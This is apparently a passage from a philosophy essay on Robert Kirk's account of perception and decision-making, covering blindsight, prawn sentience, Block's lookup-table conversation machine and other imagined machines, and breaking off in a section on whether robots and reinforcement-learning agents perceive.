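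Kirk uses the rabbitoid to separate perception in the full sense from conscious perception, though the two usually go together. The rabbitoid perceives in the full sense because it gathers information, interprets it and makes choices. But what is happening around it doesn't affect it directly, and Kirk thinks this is why it would have no conscious perception. He doesn't suggest that rabbitoids ever existed, and he thinks natural selection would soon have got rid of them. He suggests that an engineer building an artificial decider could leave out this direct effect, and would probably have less work to do.

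### Instantaneity and priority

The feature that the rabbitoid lacks is what Kirk calls *direct activity*. He distinguishes four ways in which perceptual information can affect a decider:

| What the information does | Kirk's example |
|---|---|
| It acts directly on interpretation, assessment and decision-making. | You hear a tiger growling outside the door and decide to jump out of the window. |
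| It changes what you do or can do, without any apparent experience. | A word you didn't notice affects how you read an ambiguous one. |
| It makes a thought or image come to mind. | You remember some grapes you saw in the kitchen and go down to get them. |
| It joins your general stock of knowledge without your being conscious of it. | The rabbitoid stores the fact that there is a fox behind it. |

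Only the first is direct activity. Kirk defines it by two characteristics, *instantaneity* and *priority*. Information has instantaneity if it gives the creature certain abilities almost at once, without having to recall, guess or wait for a thought to come to mind. For example, if you see a book and want to read it, your hand goes straight to the right place. A creature that can talk can also say what it sees, but Kirk thinks the other abilities matter more.

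Blindsight patients gain some abilities at once, but they have to guess before they can use them. They also get less detailed information than normal vision provides, but Kirk doesn't think this is the only important difference. He imagines someone whose eyesight is just as poor but who doesn't need to guess. That person's information would have instantaneity.

Information has priority if it acts on interpretation, assessment and decision-making whether or not it is relevant to the creature's current goals. In Kirk's example, he is driving to London and comes to a road block. His goal was to stay on the same road, but the diversion signs prompt him to change that goal. Unless he shuts his eyes or looks away, he can't stop the signs from having this effect. Priority doesn't guarantee a sensible response, since a careless driver may see the signs and carry on.

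Priority rules out a cleverer rabbitoid that "just knows" there is a fox behind it as soon as the fox arrives. This knowledge would be immediate in the ordinary sense, but it would affect the rabbitoid's decisions only if it bore on what the rabbitoid was already trying to do, so it wouldn't prompt the rabbitoid to stop looking for lettuces and try to escape. Kirk says that instantaneity and priority are two aspects of one property, because he defines the abilities involved in instantaneity to include those that priority brings.

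Other philosophers, including Michael Tye, say that information in conscious perception is "poised" to affect thought and decisions. Kirk objects that much information, such as what you did yesterday, is ready for use without being conscious. He also thinks that an experience is something actually happening, and can't consist only in information being ready for use. So he requires that the information already be affecting the creature's decision-making, even if the creature ends up doing nothing about it.

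### A mouse in sight and a dog in earshot

Kirk's main example of direct activity is his cat, Zoë. She is sitting at the foot of a tree when she sees a mouse and hears a dog barking further away. Neither the sight nor the sound automatically makes her do anything. Seeing the mouse lets her know which way to go to get closer to it, and hearing the dog lets her know which way to escape. If the dog comes nearer, she can forget the mouse and climb the tree. She doesn't have to search her memory or guess where the dog is.

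To do this, Zoë must be able to tell the mouse from the dog. Kirk says that in doing so she also distinguishes between two processes inside her, one that gives her information about the mouse and one about the dog. She doesn't need to think of them as inner processes or have any concept of experience. The mouse and the dog just "strike the cat differently". Kirk thinks this is enough for there to be something it is like for Zoë to see the mouse, and something else it is like for her to hear the dog.

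His argument for this builds on his case against zombies. He imagines that a man's brain processes cause coloured patterns on the soles of his feet. The patterns might match the processes exactly, but the man would never notice them, because they would have no effect on his thinking. Kirk then applies the same idea to any creature with the basic package and direct activity:

1. Suppose such a creature meets every condition for conscious perception that concerns how it works, but is not conscious.
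2. Then some further ingredient would make it conscious.
3. The ingredient couldn't make any relevant difference to how the creature handles information, because everything of that kind is already in place.
4. So the creature couldn't notice whatever the ingredient added, any more than the man notices the patterns on his feet.
5. But conscious creatures can notice and attend to their experiences.
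6. So there can be no such ingredient, and the creature is conscious already.

The argument depends on the assumption that the basic package and direct activity cover everything relevant about how a conscious creature works. Kirk supports this by asking how Zoë could change her goals in response to the barking if she weren't conscious of it. A critic may answer that the information could reach her unconsciously. Kirk replies that when people take in information unconsciously, it lacks instantaneity and priority. That may be true of known human cases, but it doesn't show that information with both features must be conscious. Philosophers such as Carruthers would say that Kirk has left out the ability to think about one's own experiences. Kirk thinks they confuse having an experience with being aware of having it.

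Hauser accepts the argument against a further ingredient but not Kirk's conclusion about Zoë. He agrees that if science can discover what consciousness consists in, the answer must concern how creatures work. But he says it "remains powerfully unclear" to him why Kirk's chosen functions, or any others, must bring experience with them. This objection seems right. Kirk's argument works by ruling out alternatives, and such an argument can show *that* something is so without showing *why*. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that consciousness depends on other functions. However, Hauser's doubts are about consciousness, so they don't affect whether Zoë perceives in the full sense.

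### Directing behaviour and reporting

Dennett distinguished two kinds of awareness long before Kirk's book. His 1965 doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*, has separate sections on awareness and control and on awareness and speaking. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), which grew out of the thesis, he defines two senses of "aware". In one, a person is aware of something if information about it reaches the part of the brain that produces speech. In the other, an animal or person is aware of something if information about it is directing their current behaviour.

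A driver who is deep in conversation may slow down for a bend and be unable to say afterwards that there was one. She was aware of the bend in the sense that information about it guided her driving, but perhaps not in the sense of being able to report it. Kirk's full perception falls between these two. A cat can have it without being able to report anything, but information that only directs a reflex isn't enough.

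Block makes a different distinction, between *phenomenal consciousness* and *access consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. It is access conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block doesn't require speech, because he wants to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees.

Block uses the distinction to criticise a common argument about blindsight. Blindsight patients aren't conscious of what is in the blind part of their visual field, and they don't use information about it to plan what they do. The argument concludes that the purpose of conscious experience is to make information usable. Block objects that the patients seem to lack both kinds of consciousness. Their failure to use the information may be due to the missing access, in which case we couldn't infer from it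 what experience does.

To separate the two, Block imagines *superblindsight*. A patient learns to guess unprompted, until he finds himself thinking there is an X in the blind part of his view. He can reason about the X and act on what he knows, but he says he doesn't see it. In Block's terms, he has access consciousness of the X without phenomenal consciousness. Kirk would also deny that he consciously sees the X, since the information comes to him as a thought. As far as anyone knows, no such patient exists.

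Block's opposite example is more of a problem for Kirk. You are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been making a deafening noise outside for some time. Block thinks you were experiencing the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. If so, you may have had an experience that wasn't acting on your decisions, and direct activity wouldn't be necessary for consciousness. Kirk could reply that the noise was affecting you before noon, for example by making you lean closer to hear your friend. But people also raise their voices in noisy places automatically, and an automatic effect wouldn't be enough for him.

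### The person or the visual system?

Whether perception can be unconscious also depends on who or what perceives. Phillips and Block (2016), in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, agree that the visual system can represent things without the person being aware of them, but disagree about whether the *person* ever perceives anything in such cases. The philosopher Ian Phillips starts from Burge's account, on which perception must involve perceptual constancy and must belong to the individual. We have good reason to attribute it to the individual when the information is available to guide what the individual does as an agent.

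Phillips argues that blindsight fails the first condition. Two patients he discusses seem able to detect only sharp edges in brightness and sudden changes. DB matches colours by the wavelength of the light reaching his eyes, so he wouldn't recognise a surface as the same colour under different lighting. This matters less on Kirk's account, which doesn't require such constancy.

Phillips thinks that experiments with subliminal stimuli fail the second condition. In one study by Liam Norman and colleagues, people identified the colour of a shape after a brief flash of a coloured surface that they couldn't detect. They were about 25 milliseconds faster when the two surfaces had the same colour, even though the lighting had changed and the wavelengths no longer matched. This is good evidence of colour constancy without awareness. But Phillips suggests that the flash only made it easier for the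 visual system to process the same colour again, and that the person could do nothing with the information.

Block prefers experiments with continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a bright pattern that changes ten times a second and the other sees a still picture. The pattern can keep people from noticing the picture for several seconds or even minutes. In one experiment, the hidden picture was a male or female face, and the researchers paired one of them with an electric shock. People's skin then reacted to that face although they were unaware of seeing it. Phillips replies that such reactions belong to the autonomic nervous system, which controls things like sweating. Kirk would agree, since he used sweating to show that a useful reaction may not be perception.

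In another experiment by Yi Jiang and colleagues, the hidden picture had a nude on one side and a scrambled image on the other. People then judged which way a faint striped patch was tilted. They do this more accurately where they are paying attention, so their accuracy showed whether the nude had attracted or repelled their attention. Male nudes usually repelled the attention of heterosexual men, but tended to attract the attention of heterosexual women and gay men or have no effect on it. The researchers excluded anyone who noticed a difference between the two sides. Block thinks this is perception by the person, because the effect depends on the person's sexual preferences.

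Phillips points out that people's pupils also react to erotic pictures according to their sexual preferences, and we don't normally think of that as something a person does. He adds that an experimenter can't change someone's sexual preferences from one trial to the next, so the experiment can't show that the preference guides attention on each trial. Block answers that even the pupil's response to light is less of a simple reflex than scientists once thought. He also denies that perception must involve a person's central control of action to belong to the person.

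Phillips has the stronger argument by Kirk's criterion. The hidden nude affects where people attend, but they can't use information about it to decide where to look. A stronger experiment would resemble the one in which rats came to dislike their food pellets. Hungry people could learn to associate two hidden symbols with different foods, then eat one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. If the symbol for that food immediately stopped attracting their attention, the effect would depend on what they currently wanted. But it might still be only an automatic reaction that varies with appetite. To meet Kirk's criterion, the information would also have to help them choose between actions.

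### Unaware or only cautious?

Phillips also doubts whether people in these experiments are completely unaware. Someone who says "I didn't see it" may have had a faint experience and been reluctant to call it seeing. Suppose a faint light produces a brain signal with an average strength of 1, and a blank screen produces one with an average of 0, both varying from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious person who says "yes" only when the signal is above 2 will report 16% of the lights. But if we show her the light in one of two intervals and ask which one it was in, she only has to pick the interval with the stronger signal, and she will be right 76% of the time. Her caution about saying "yes" would therefore be enough to make her seem to have blindsight.

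Caution can't easily explain all the evidence. In this example, the person would also say "yes" to 2.3% of blank screens. The two rates imply that the average signals differ by 1, however cautious she is. Standard theory predicts that she will be √2 times as sensitive when choosing between two intervals, because she has two signals to compare. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) reports that this relation does not hold in blindsight. Even after researchers correct for the expected difference, patients are much worse at saying whether a light appeared than at choosing between intervals. The paper also treats patients' inability to tell their correct answers from their mistakes as a sign of blindsight.

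Other studies suggest that the answer depends on how researchers ask about awareness. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) initially found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but a further experiment suggested that she had conscious but severely degraded vision. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested another patient's ability to judge orientation, colour, contrast and motion, and found that different measures of awareness led to different conclusions about what she experienced.

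*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) reports that blindsight seems to disappear when people can choose between several levels of experience, such as "weak" and "almost clear", instead of only "seen" and "not seen". Several apparent cases of unconscious perception in healthy people have disappeared in the same way. The paper doesn't deny that blindsight and unconscious perception are possible. But on these scales, a patient who has a vague feeling that something moved may choose "weak experience" without having had any *visual* experience. Some patients do describe such feelings. Kirk quotes one, known as GY, who found that describing his experience was as hard as telling a blind man what it is like to see.

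The dispute is still open. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, describes two opposing views, that blindsight is perception without consciousness and that it is degraded vision. Michel and Lau accept in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that caution combined with degraded vision could explain some of the studies. Phillips (2021) argues in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* that we should assume perception is always conscious unless the evidence shows otherwise. That goes too far, since the difference between the two kinds of test still needs explaining. But Phillips has shown that it is much harder than it looks to find a case where a person, as an individual, perceives something without being aware of it.

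Kirk could accept that people sometimes perceive things unconsciously or that they never do. One patient, DF, could turn her hand to fit a slot but couldn't say which way the slot was pointing. If the information had both instantaneity and priority, and so was directly active, but she had no experience of the slot, then direct activity wouldn't be enough for consciousness. Kirk suggests that she may have had some experience that was too unlike normal sight for her to call it seeing. He could also say that the information was for the system that controlled her hand and not for her, like the signals that keep a cat balanced on a fence. If it turned out that people themselves, as opposed to systems within them, never perceive anything unconsciously, full and conscious perception might always occur together in humans, but a creature like the rabbitoid could still have one without the other.

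### What follows for the prawns

This bears on the prawns that the cook put on the hot plate. Kirk mentions one species that defends its territory in fights to the death that can last for hours. Its members also form pairs and seem to tell their partners from strangers. He concludes that if they are reflex systems, they must be of the most flexible type, and that it is unclear whether they are deciders.

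If reflexes explained everything a prawn does, then on Kirk's account it wouldn't perceive in the full sense and so couldn't have conscious perceptions. The Weather Watchers give some reason to doubt that control is strictly necessary. But they seemed to be perceivers because they interpreted what they saw and cared about it, and a prawn with only reflexes would do neither. So failing Kirk's criterion would be good evidence against conscious perception, though not proof.

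Showing that prawns are deciders would not be enough to show that they are conscious. We would also need to know whether information acts on them directly. For example, a prawn that notices a predator during a fight might stop fighting and hide, but we would need further experiments to show that this wasn't just one set of reflexes replacing another. Even if prawns had direct activity, Hauser could still ask why experience should accompany it.

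A study of hermit crabs, distant relatives of prawns, shows how hard this evidence is to interpret. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) gave the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were more likely to leave the types of shell they liked less. They may have been weighing the shock against the value of the shell, but a good shell might also just raise the level of shock needed to trigger an escape.

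Kirk's conditions for conscious perception also don't settle whether an animal feels pain. He says they are neither necessary nor sufficient for every kind of experience. He thinks we can understand other kinds by their similarity to conscious perception, but he doesn't work out an account of pain in the book. A prawn that failed his criterion might therefore still feel something when it touched a hot plate, though he gives us little reason to think so. Evidence that prawns make decisions would not have proved that the cook's prawns were in pain, though evidence that they never do would have helped his defence.

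## Imagined machines that behave like deciders

Almost all the evidence about rats, bees and prawns is behavioural, and a critic can usually think of a simpler mechanism that would produce the same behaviour. Better experiments make such mechanisms less likely. But Kirk thinks behaviour alone could never establish whether a system is a decider, because a machine that isn't a decider could behave just like a person. He supports this with three imaginary machines, then describes some equally strange systems that he thinks are deciders.

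Kirk's argument depends on the moderate realism of everyday psychology. For the same reason, he would deny that a magpie controlled by a table of ready-made responses ever decided anything. He says we call someone intelligent only if we take her to be working out what to do from her own assessment of her situation. He bases this on what people say when they think such cases over, and he admits that his "sociological investigations" have been limited.

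The realism is moderate because it requires only that some process inside the creature count as the working out. The process doesn't have to involve sentences in the brain or nerve cells, and Kirk says everyday psychology doesn't even require it to be physical. But this realism still makes a claim about the world that could be false. If scientists discovered that teams of tiny people controlled many otherwise normal human beings, much of what we believe about those human beings would be wrong. Kirk thinks this is about as likely as discovering that stones don't break windows.

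### The giant and the empty room

Kirk's first machine looks like an enormous human being. Puppeteers inside it watch its surroundings, plan what it will do and make it walk and talk as a giant might. To anyone who doesn't know about the puppeteers, it seems to interpret information and make decisions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that nothing should count as having psychological states if its vital parts also have them. This rule would exclude the giant, but Kirk wants to know what is actually wrong with it.

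Suppose the giant has walked a long way, and the operators make it sit down on a hillside and say "I feel tired". The operators have been sitting comfortably all day, so the words don't express anything they feel, and the giant isn't tired either. The only decision is the operators' decision to make the giant act tired.

In another example, the giant is standing next to a building, with its eyes level with an upstairs window. The operators already know that the room behind the window is empty, and the lookout who normally watches through the giant's eyes is taking a break. When someone in the street shouts "What can you see?", the operators turn the giant's head and make it answer "Just an empty room". They heard the question and are answering from what they already knew, though the giant seems to have heard it, looked into the room and reported what it saw. Nobody acquires any visual information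 about the room, so the giant has none to use.

A person could also bluff by turning towards a room she knows is empty and answering with her eyes shut, so one misleading answer doesn't show that the giant never sees anything. But the giant still wouldn't perceive in the full sense if the lookout came back. The lookout would learn that the room was empty, and the operators would use his report to keep up a convincing performance, which is their goal. The giant has no goals that the information could serve.

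A behaviourist might reply that the giant's thinking consists in its behaving appropriately. Kirk answers that no event in its behaviour could count as the giant making up its mind. The operators' discussions could count only as the operators making up their own minds.

### A store of every sensible conversation

The giant has thinking people inside it, but Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a conversation without any thinking inside it. Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He objects that judges are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

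Block therefore considers a stricter standard that doesn't depend on a judge. On this standard, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. This is harder to refute than most behaviourist definitions. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block's machine is meant to be an example of an unintelligent system that could do so.

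Kirk's version of the recipe has four steps:

1. Set a time limit of an hour, and suppose that nobody can type more than 1,000 characters in that time on a keyboard with 60 characters.
2. Generate every possible sequence. With 60 choices for each of 1,000 places, there are about 60¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, which is more than 1 followed by 1,778 zeros.
3. Get millions of research students to keep only the sequences that read as conversations between two people in which the second person's remarks are always sensible.
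4. Store these conversations in a computer and mark where each remark begins and ends.

The computer's program is simple. When a visitor types something, it finds the first stored conversation, in alphabetical order, that begins with the whole exchange so far, and prints the next remark. If a visitor asks whether it likes cats, the first match might continue with "Only when they're asleep". If the visitor then asks why, the computer looks for a conversation that begins with all three remarks. It can also deal with nonsense, because some stored conversations begin with nonsense and continue with a sensible reply to it.

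The machine doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. If the visitor asks about cats again, it may print a stored complaint about having to repeat itself, so it isn't a pure reflex system. It doesn't fit any of Kirk's reflex types, because each remark it prints helps determine the next one, which breaks his rule against cascading.

Even so, Kirk agrees with Block that the machine has about as much intelligence as a toaster. It only matches one string of characters with another. It doesn't analyse the grammar or meaning of the visitor's remarks, and it doesn't compare possible replies, because the reply was in the store before the visitor arrived. If the students had let in a million lines of rubbish, the machine would print those in the same way. Matching strings like this isn't interpreting a question, assessing a situation or deciding what to say.

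Block uses a story about chess to explain the mistake we make about his machine. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. But he is only copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so the brilliance is theirs. In the same way, Block says, all the intelligence the machine shows is its programmers'. Kirk thinks this is true but misleading, because it suggests that the machine fails *because* other people did the thinking. As Block points out, the store could have come about by chance. Kirk imagines a freak electrical storm producing it. No programmers would then have done the thinking, but the machine would still not be working anything out.

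Block extends the idea from conversation to behaviour in general. In one example, a Martian's eyes send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If each picture had only 100 dots, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible pictures and about 10³⁰¹ possible series of ten pictures. These numbers are huge but finite, so in principle a store could contain a suitable movement for every series of sensory inputs in a lifetime. A robot with such a store would pass every test that psychologists have given to rats and bees.

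### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Nobody could build such a store in practice. Using different assumptions from Kirk's, Block estimates that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because the machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist claims that intelligence *is* a capacity for sensible behaviour, and one coherent counterexample refutes a claim about what something is.

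This is a good reply to the behaviourist, but behaviour can still be good evidence. A real animal's brain has limited room, so an animal that behaves sensibly in a great many new situations can't be relying on a stored response for each. The example gives us no reason to think a cat might work by looking up responses. It does show that we are inferring something about the cat's insides when we call it a decider.

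*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block has drawn the wrong lesson, and that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The time limit could be taken to support this, since the machine has nothing left to say after an hour, but Block points out that people also stop talking eventually, if only because they die. If the store covered a whole human lifetime, the difference in behaviour would appear only after the person was dead, and it is hard to believe that this difference makes one of them intelligent and the other not.

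### A robot that follows a table

The machine-table robot, which Kirk had already discussed in a 1986 article, is a closer rival to a real person. Its designers don't prepare any conversations or sequences of behaviour, and it has no time limit. Instead, its computer contains an enormous table that describes how a particular person's brain works. Kirk assumes for the sake of argument that the brain's present state and the input from the senses fix both its next state and its output. Each row of the table gives these four things as numbers. An invented row might look like this:

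| Input | Present state | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4071 | 88 | 89 | 512 |

Suppose the robot has just taken a sip of white wine. The number 4071 stands for everything affecting its senses at that instant, including the yellow of the wine, its taste, the hum of a refrigerator and the weight of the glass. The number 88 stands for the robot's state, carried over from the previous instant. The program finds the row that starts with 4071 and 88, changes the state number to 89, and sends the output 512 to the robot's mouth, which starts to say, "I like the hint of gooseberry in this wine." At the next instant the input might be 4093, and the program looks for the row that starts with 4093 and 89. The rest of the sentence comes out the same way.

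Kirk objects that nothing inside the robot is the processing of the taste. The number 4071 is an arbitrary label for the whole set of inputs, and no part of it stands for gooseberry. If the refrigerator had been silent, the input might have been 17, and a different row might have produced the same remark. The two rows would have nothing in common that marked the taste, even though it was present both times. In a person, by contrast, the events involved in tasting wine are distinct from those involved in seeing its colour or hearing a refrigerator.

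Even if an engineer chose the numbers so that the first few digits stood for what the robot saw and the last few for what it tasted, the program would still match the whole number at once. The robot would then be left with a single new state number, with no separate parts for the effects of seeing and tasting. Kirk says this robot has too much integration, whereas the giant had too little.

He concludes that the robot isn't in control of what it says about the wine. When it says it likes the gooseberry, it is either lying or doesn't know what it is doing. A liar has to know the truth, but the robot can't separate the taste from everything else and so can't know anything about it, which means it doesn't know what it is doing.

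Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the simplest Turing-machine version of functionalism identifies mental states with total states of the machine. On that view, the robot would share the person's mental states because it has the same table. Kirk's example is a good reason to prefer a version that looks at the parts of a state, because a person's thought about the wine is only one of many things going on in her at that moment, while the number 88 stands for all of them together.

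### Is Kirk asking too much of everyday psychology?

One could object that the taste makes its own difference to the robot. If the wine had tasted of apples, the program would have used a different row and the robot would have mentioned apples. Anyone who compared enough rows could work out exactly what taste contributes to its behaviour. Kirk could reply that the observer makes this comparison, while the robot uses one row at a time. A pattern across rows the robot might have used is not an event, and his realism requires actual events that amount to tasting.

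Kirk considers the worry that it seems odd for words like "taste" and "notice" to require separate processes, since ordinary people developed these words without knowing anything about how the brain processes information. He says that the requirement is very broad. To be genuinely talking about a certain experience, a speaker must be able to separate it in thought from other experiences.

Few people would disagree with that, but it doesn't quite establish what Kirk needs. The robot *behaves* as if it can separate taste from colour. It could sort wines by flavour and ignore how they looked. We can deny that it separates them in thought only if we already assume that doing so requires separate internal processes. So Kirk's argument won't persuade a behaviourist, but it shows what the rest of us are committed to if we think noticing a flavour is something that happens in a person.

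The flavour of the wine must be able to affect our thoughts separately from the colour or the hum. This can't require each sense organ to have its own channel all the way through, because much of what we call the taste of wine is its smell, and the two combine in the brain before we can say anything about either.

The fault seems to be in the machine, but the case against it is strongest when the robot talks about its experiences. A table could also control a robot rabbit. The rabbit would never claim to taste anything, so it couldn't be lying or talking without knowing what it meant. Kirk holds that seeing a fox and smelling lettuce must be distinct processes in an animal, but for the rabbit he has to rely directly on our idea of what perceiving is.

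What would we say if human brains turned out to work by tables? Block considers a similar question about his own machine and isn't sure of the answer. If "intelligence" means whatever kind of processing goes on in human beings, he would then have to admit that his machine was intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can admit that God would exist in that case and still not believe in God. Similarly, Kirk can be confident that the robot isn't a decider as long as he is confident that people don't work as it does. If we found such tables in our friends' heads, many of us would probably give up Kirk's view of deciding before we stopped believing that our friends make decisions.

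### A brain of computers and a brain of people

Kirk next imagines replacing every neurone, or nerve cell, in a person's head with a tiny computer. Each computer responds to incoming signals exactly as the original cell did and has the same connections to its neighbours. Other devices, or extra instructions in the program, do the work of the chemicals that carry signals between cells. Kirk thinks the result would still be a decider. The signals from the tongue and the eyes would follow their old routes and affect the rest of the brain in the same ways, so all the processes of interpreting and deciding would remain.

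In the other case, known as the homunculus-head, people take the place of the computers. A vast number of tiny people sit inside a living human body, and each follows rules for doing one neurone's job. One person's rule might be to press a button whenever three of her neighbours press theirs. Block mentions such systems as raising doubts about functionalism, because it is hard to believe that a crowd of button-pressers has a mind. Kirk asks only whether the whole system is a decider, and he thinks it is.

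He rejected the giant, which also has people inside it, but the homunculus-head works differently. Suppose we ask it what it can see through the upstairs window. Light from the room strikes its eyes, and the people who stand in for the first nerve cells press their buttons. This prompts others to press theirs, and eventually the mouth says that the room is empty. Nobody inside needs to know that there is a room or that anyone has asked a question. The homunculus-head would go blind if the people doing the work of the visual system took a break, whereas the giant gave the same answer as before when its lookout took one.

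The people inside the homunculus-head think and make decisions, but their decisions do not explain its behaviour. One of them may decide to press her button because she wants her wages, which has nothing to do with why the system says that the room is empty. The giant, by contrast, says that the room is empty because its operators understood the question and decided on an answer.

Kirk admits he has wavered over this case. If the tiny people rebelled or went on strike, the system would stop working, so it may seem not to be in control of itself. He replies that ordinary neurones can also stop working. He then imagines a hearing implant with tiny people inside it. As long as they did their jobs, the person with the implant would really hear, even though she depended on their goodwill.

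The cases between the two extremes are harder to judge. If the number of people inside fell to a thousand, then a hundred, with each taking over more of the brain's work, at some point one of them would have to understand what was going on outside to do her job. The system would then have become more like the giant, but Kirk gives no rule for where this happens, and there may be no sharp boundary.

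The nation state, which Kirk leaves undecided, falls somewhere in this range. A president who decides to close a border is like one of the giant's operators. A clerk who records the price of bread in one shop is more like one of the tiny people, because she may not know the national inflation rate or what the government will do about it. France seems to contain both kinds of worker, which would explain why its case has no definite answer, although the cases of the giant and the homunculus-head do.

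A decider doesn't need to copy a human brain cell by cell. Kirk counts Block's version of Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*, as a decider, whether or not it is conscious. Data has silicon chips and shares none of our brain mechanisms, but its internal states are related to one another in all the ways that everyday psychology requires.

### Could a program make a robot decide?

Kirk uses "robot" to mean a system controlled by a single ordinary computer that carries out one instruction after another. Block's machine and the table robot are both of this type and fail, but Kirk thinks they fail because of their particular programs. He also separates whether we could ever write a better program from whether one could exist. Only the second question matters for his account, since an accident could in principle produce a program that no engineer knew how to write.

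Some philosophers would reject every such program. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) argues that only living creatures literally have psychological states, because a subject's biological nature affects the psychological significance of its behaviour. Kirk's examples don't fully answer this. The person with computers for neurones and the homunculus-head both have living bodies. Commander Data is a better test, but someone who thinks that life is essential will deny that he decides anything. Kirk's best reply is that being alive isn't among the six capacities of a decider. A robot may lack the needs of a living thing, but a decider requires goals rather than those needs.

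Harnad (2003), in *Can a machine be conscious?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks robots with behavioural capacities indistinguishable from a person's could probably feel, although we could never be sure. This is compatible with Kirk's argument as long as we treat the behaviour only as evidence. A real robot couldn't contain Block's impossibly large store, so its success would suggest that it worked in some more interesting way. We would still have to look inside to find out whether it was making decisions.

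Kirk answers that a suitable program is possible, provided it gives the robot distinct causal chains for distinct kinds of perception. Suppose a robot says that it enjoys the smell of a rose but dislikes the colour. One chain must lead from the molecules that reach its smell sensor to what it says about the smell, and another from the light that reaches its camera to what it says about the colour. The chains can share a processor that switches between the part of the program that deals with smells and the part that deals with colours, as long as each part uses the results of its own earlier steps. A fault in the smell part could then leave the robot unable to tell a rose from an onion by smell but still able to judge colours as well as before.

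Block is less willing to say that the right internal organisation makes a computer intelligent. He describes a computer that controls a robot by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, and suggests that it wouldn't be doing philosophy when it imitated you doing philosophy. He then describes a similar machine that calculates the states of your neurones. This program would presumably keep the effects of smells and colours distinct, so it seems to meet Kirk's condition. If the calculations also reproduced how your brain interprets things and makes decisions, Kirk would have good reason to count the robot as a decider. Block could say that the computer was only describing those processes, but its calculations would also be controlling a real body in response to real roses.

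Kirk requires the two chains to be distinct, and also requires both to affect how the robot interprets things, assesses its situation and decides what to do. A robot would fail the second requirement if it just had two separate reflexes, such as one rule that made it praise anything that smelt like a rose and another that made it complain about anything pink. A robot that met the requirement might, when choosing flowers for a dark room, ignore the colour it disliked and take the rose for its smell.

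## Whether existing robots and language-model agents perceive

Kirk's robot with the rose is imaginary, and he doesn't say whether anyone has built a machine that perceives in the full sense. Long before he wrote, engineers were arguing about the related question of whether a robot needs to interpret its situation and weigh alternatives.

### Robots without a plan

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began making robots that moved around real rooms without building an inner model of those rooms. He held that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, examines the boldest version of this idea, that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts and relies on the kind of control we share with insects.

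A robot of this kind has a separate mechanism for each activity, such as wandering or avoiding obstacles. Each mechanism consists of small circuits that sample only a few signals, and some circuits can override others. Kirsh imagines an insect-like creature that feeds on sugar and lives among slow predators. "Feed" runs when sugar is within reach, "Run Away" runs when a predator gets too close, and "Stop Short" takes over when something looms in front. The creature never predicts what eating or fleeing would bring, though it seems to choose between food and safety. Its designer settled which activity wins by how they wired the circuits.

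This creature doesn't perceive in the full sense by Kirk's criterion, because it follows a fixed order of precedence instead of assessing and choosing. It isn't one of his reflex systems either, since the output of one circuit can suppress another. Many other systems are also neither reflex systems nor deciders.

Kirsh thinks such a design can do more than one might expect. In a jigsaw puzzle, a piece that fits now won't cause trouble later, so you can work from the gap and the pieces in front of you without planning ahead. If you can't tell which of five pieces belongs in the gap, you can try one and see where it sticks. A robot in a building with right-angled doors might recognise them all by one top corner and the opposite bottom corner. It wouldn't need a general ability to recognise objects as long as it stayed upright and nobody installed a different kind of door.

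Making tea for guests is harder. You have to know how many people are coming, put out enough cups, and stack the tray so that it survives the walk to the next room. Kirsh thinks that robots without concepts will have trouble with four things in particular:

- **Foresight.** The robot has to prepare for events that it can't yet sense.
- **Advice.** A hint from someone else may describe the task from a point of view that isn't the robot's.
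- **Competing desires.** A robot whose strongest want always wins would eat a poor breakfast now instead of keeping its appetite for a five-course lunch.
- **Failure.** When the usual adjustments don't mend a radio, a good repairer works out what could be causing the fault.

Kirsh concludes that a useful household robot would need concepts, including some grasp that objects exist independently of its viewpoint. Kirk requires less, since a cat can give up a mouse because of a dog even though it can't take advice. But Kirsh's four problems are good tests of an artificial system, because each requires information to do more than trigger the next movement.

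Even if Brooks were right about the 97%, it wouldn't follow that people rarely perceive in the full sense. A juggler may catch each ball by a process much like one of Brooks's circuits, but she can also use what she sees to stop when a toddler wanders underneath. Kirk requires only that she can use the information in this way.

### What a capable agent must have learnt

A *reinforcement-learning agent* is a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. Many are "model-free", meaning that nobody builds in a separate part for predicting what will happen. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learnt how its surroundings work, so model-free agents may support Brooks less than they seem to.

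They consider a world with a fixed number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with some probability P. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, and chooses actions. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, for instance, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then estimate every P from the agent's choices alone, with an error no greater than

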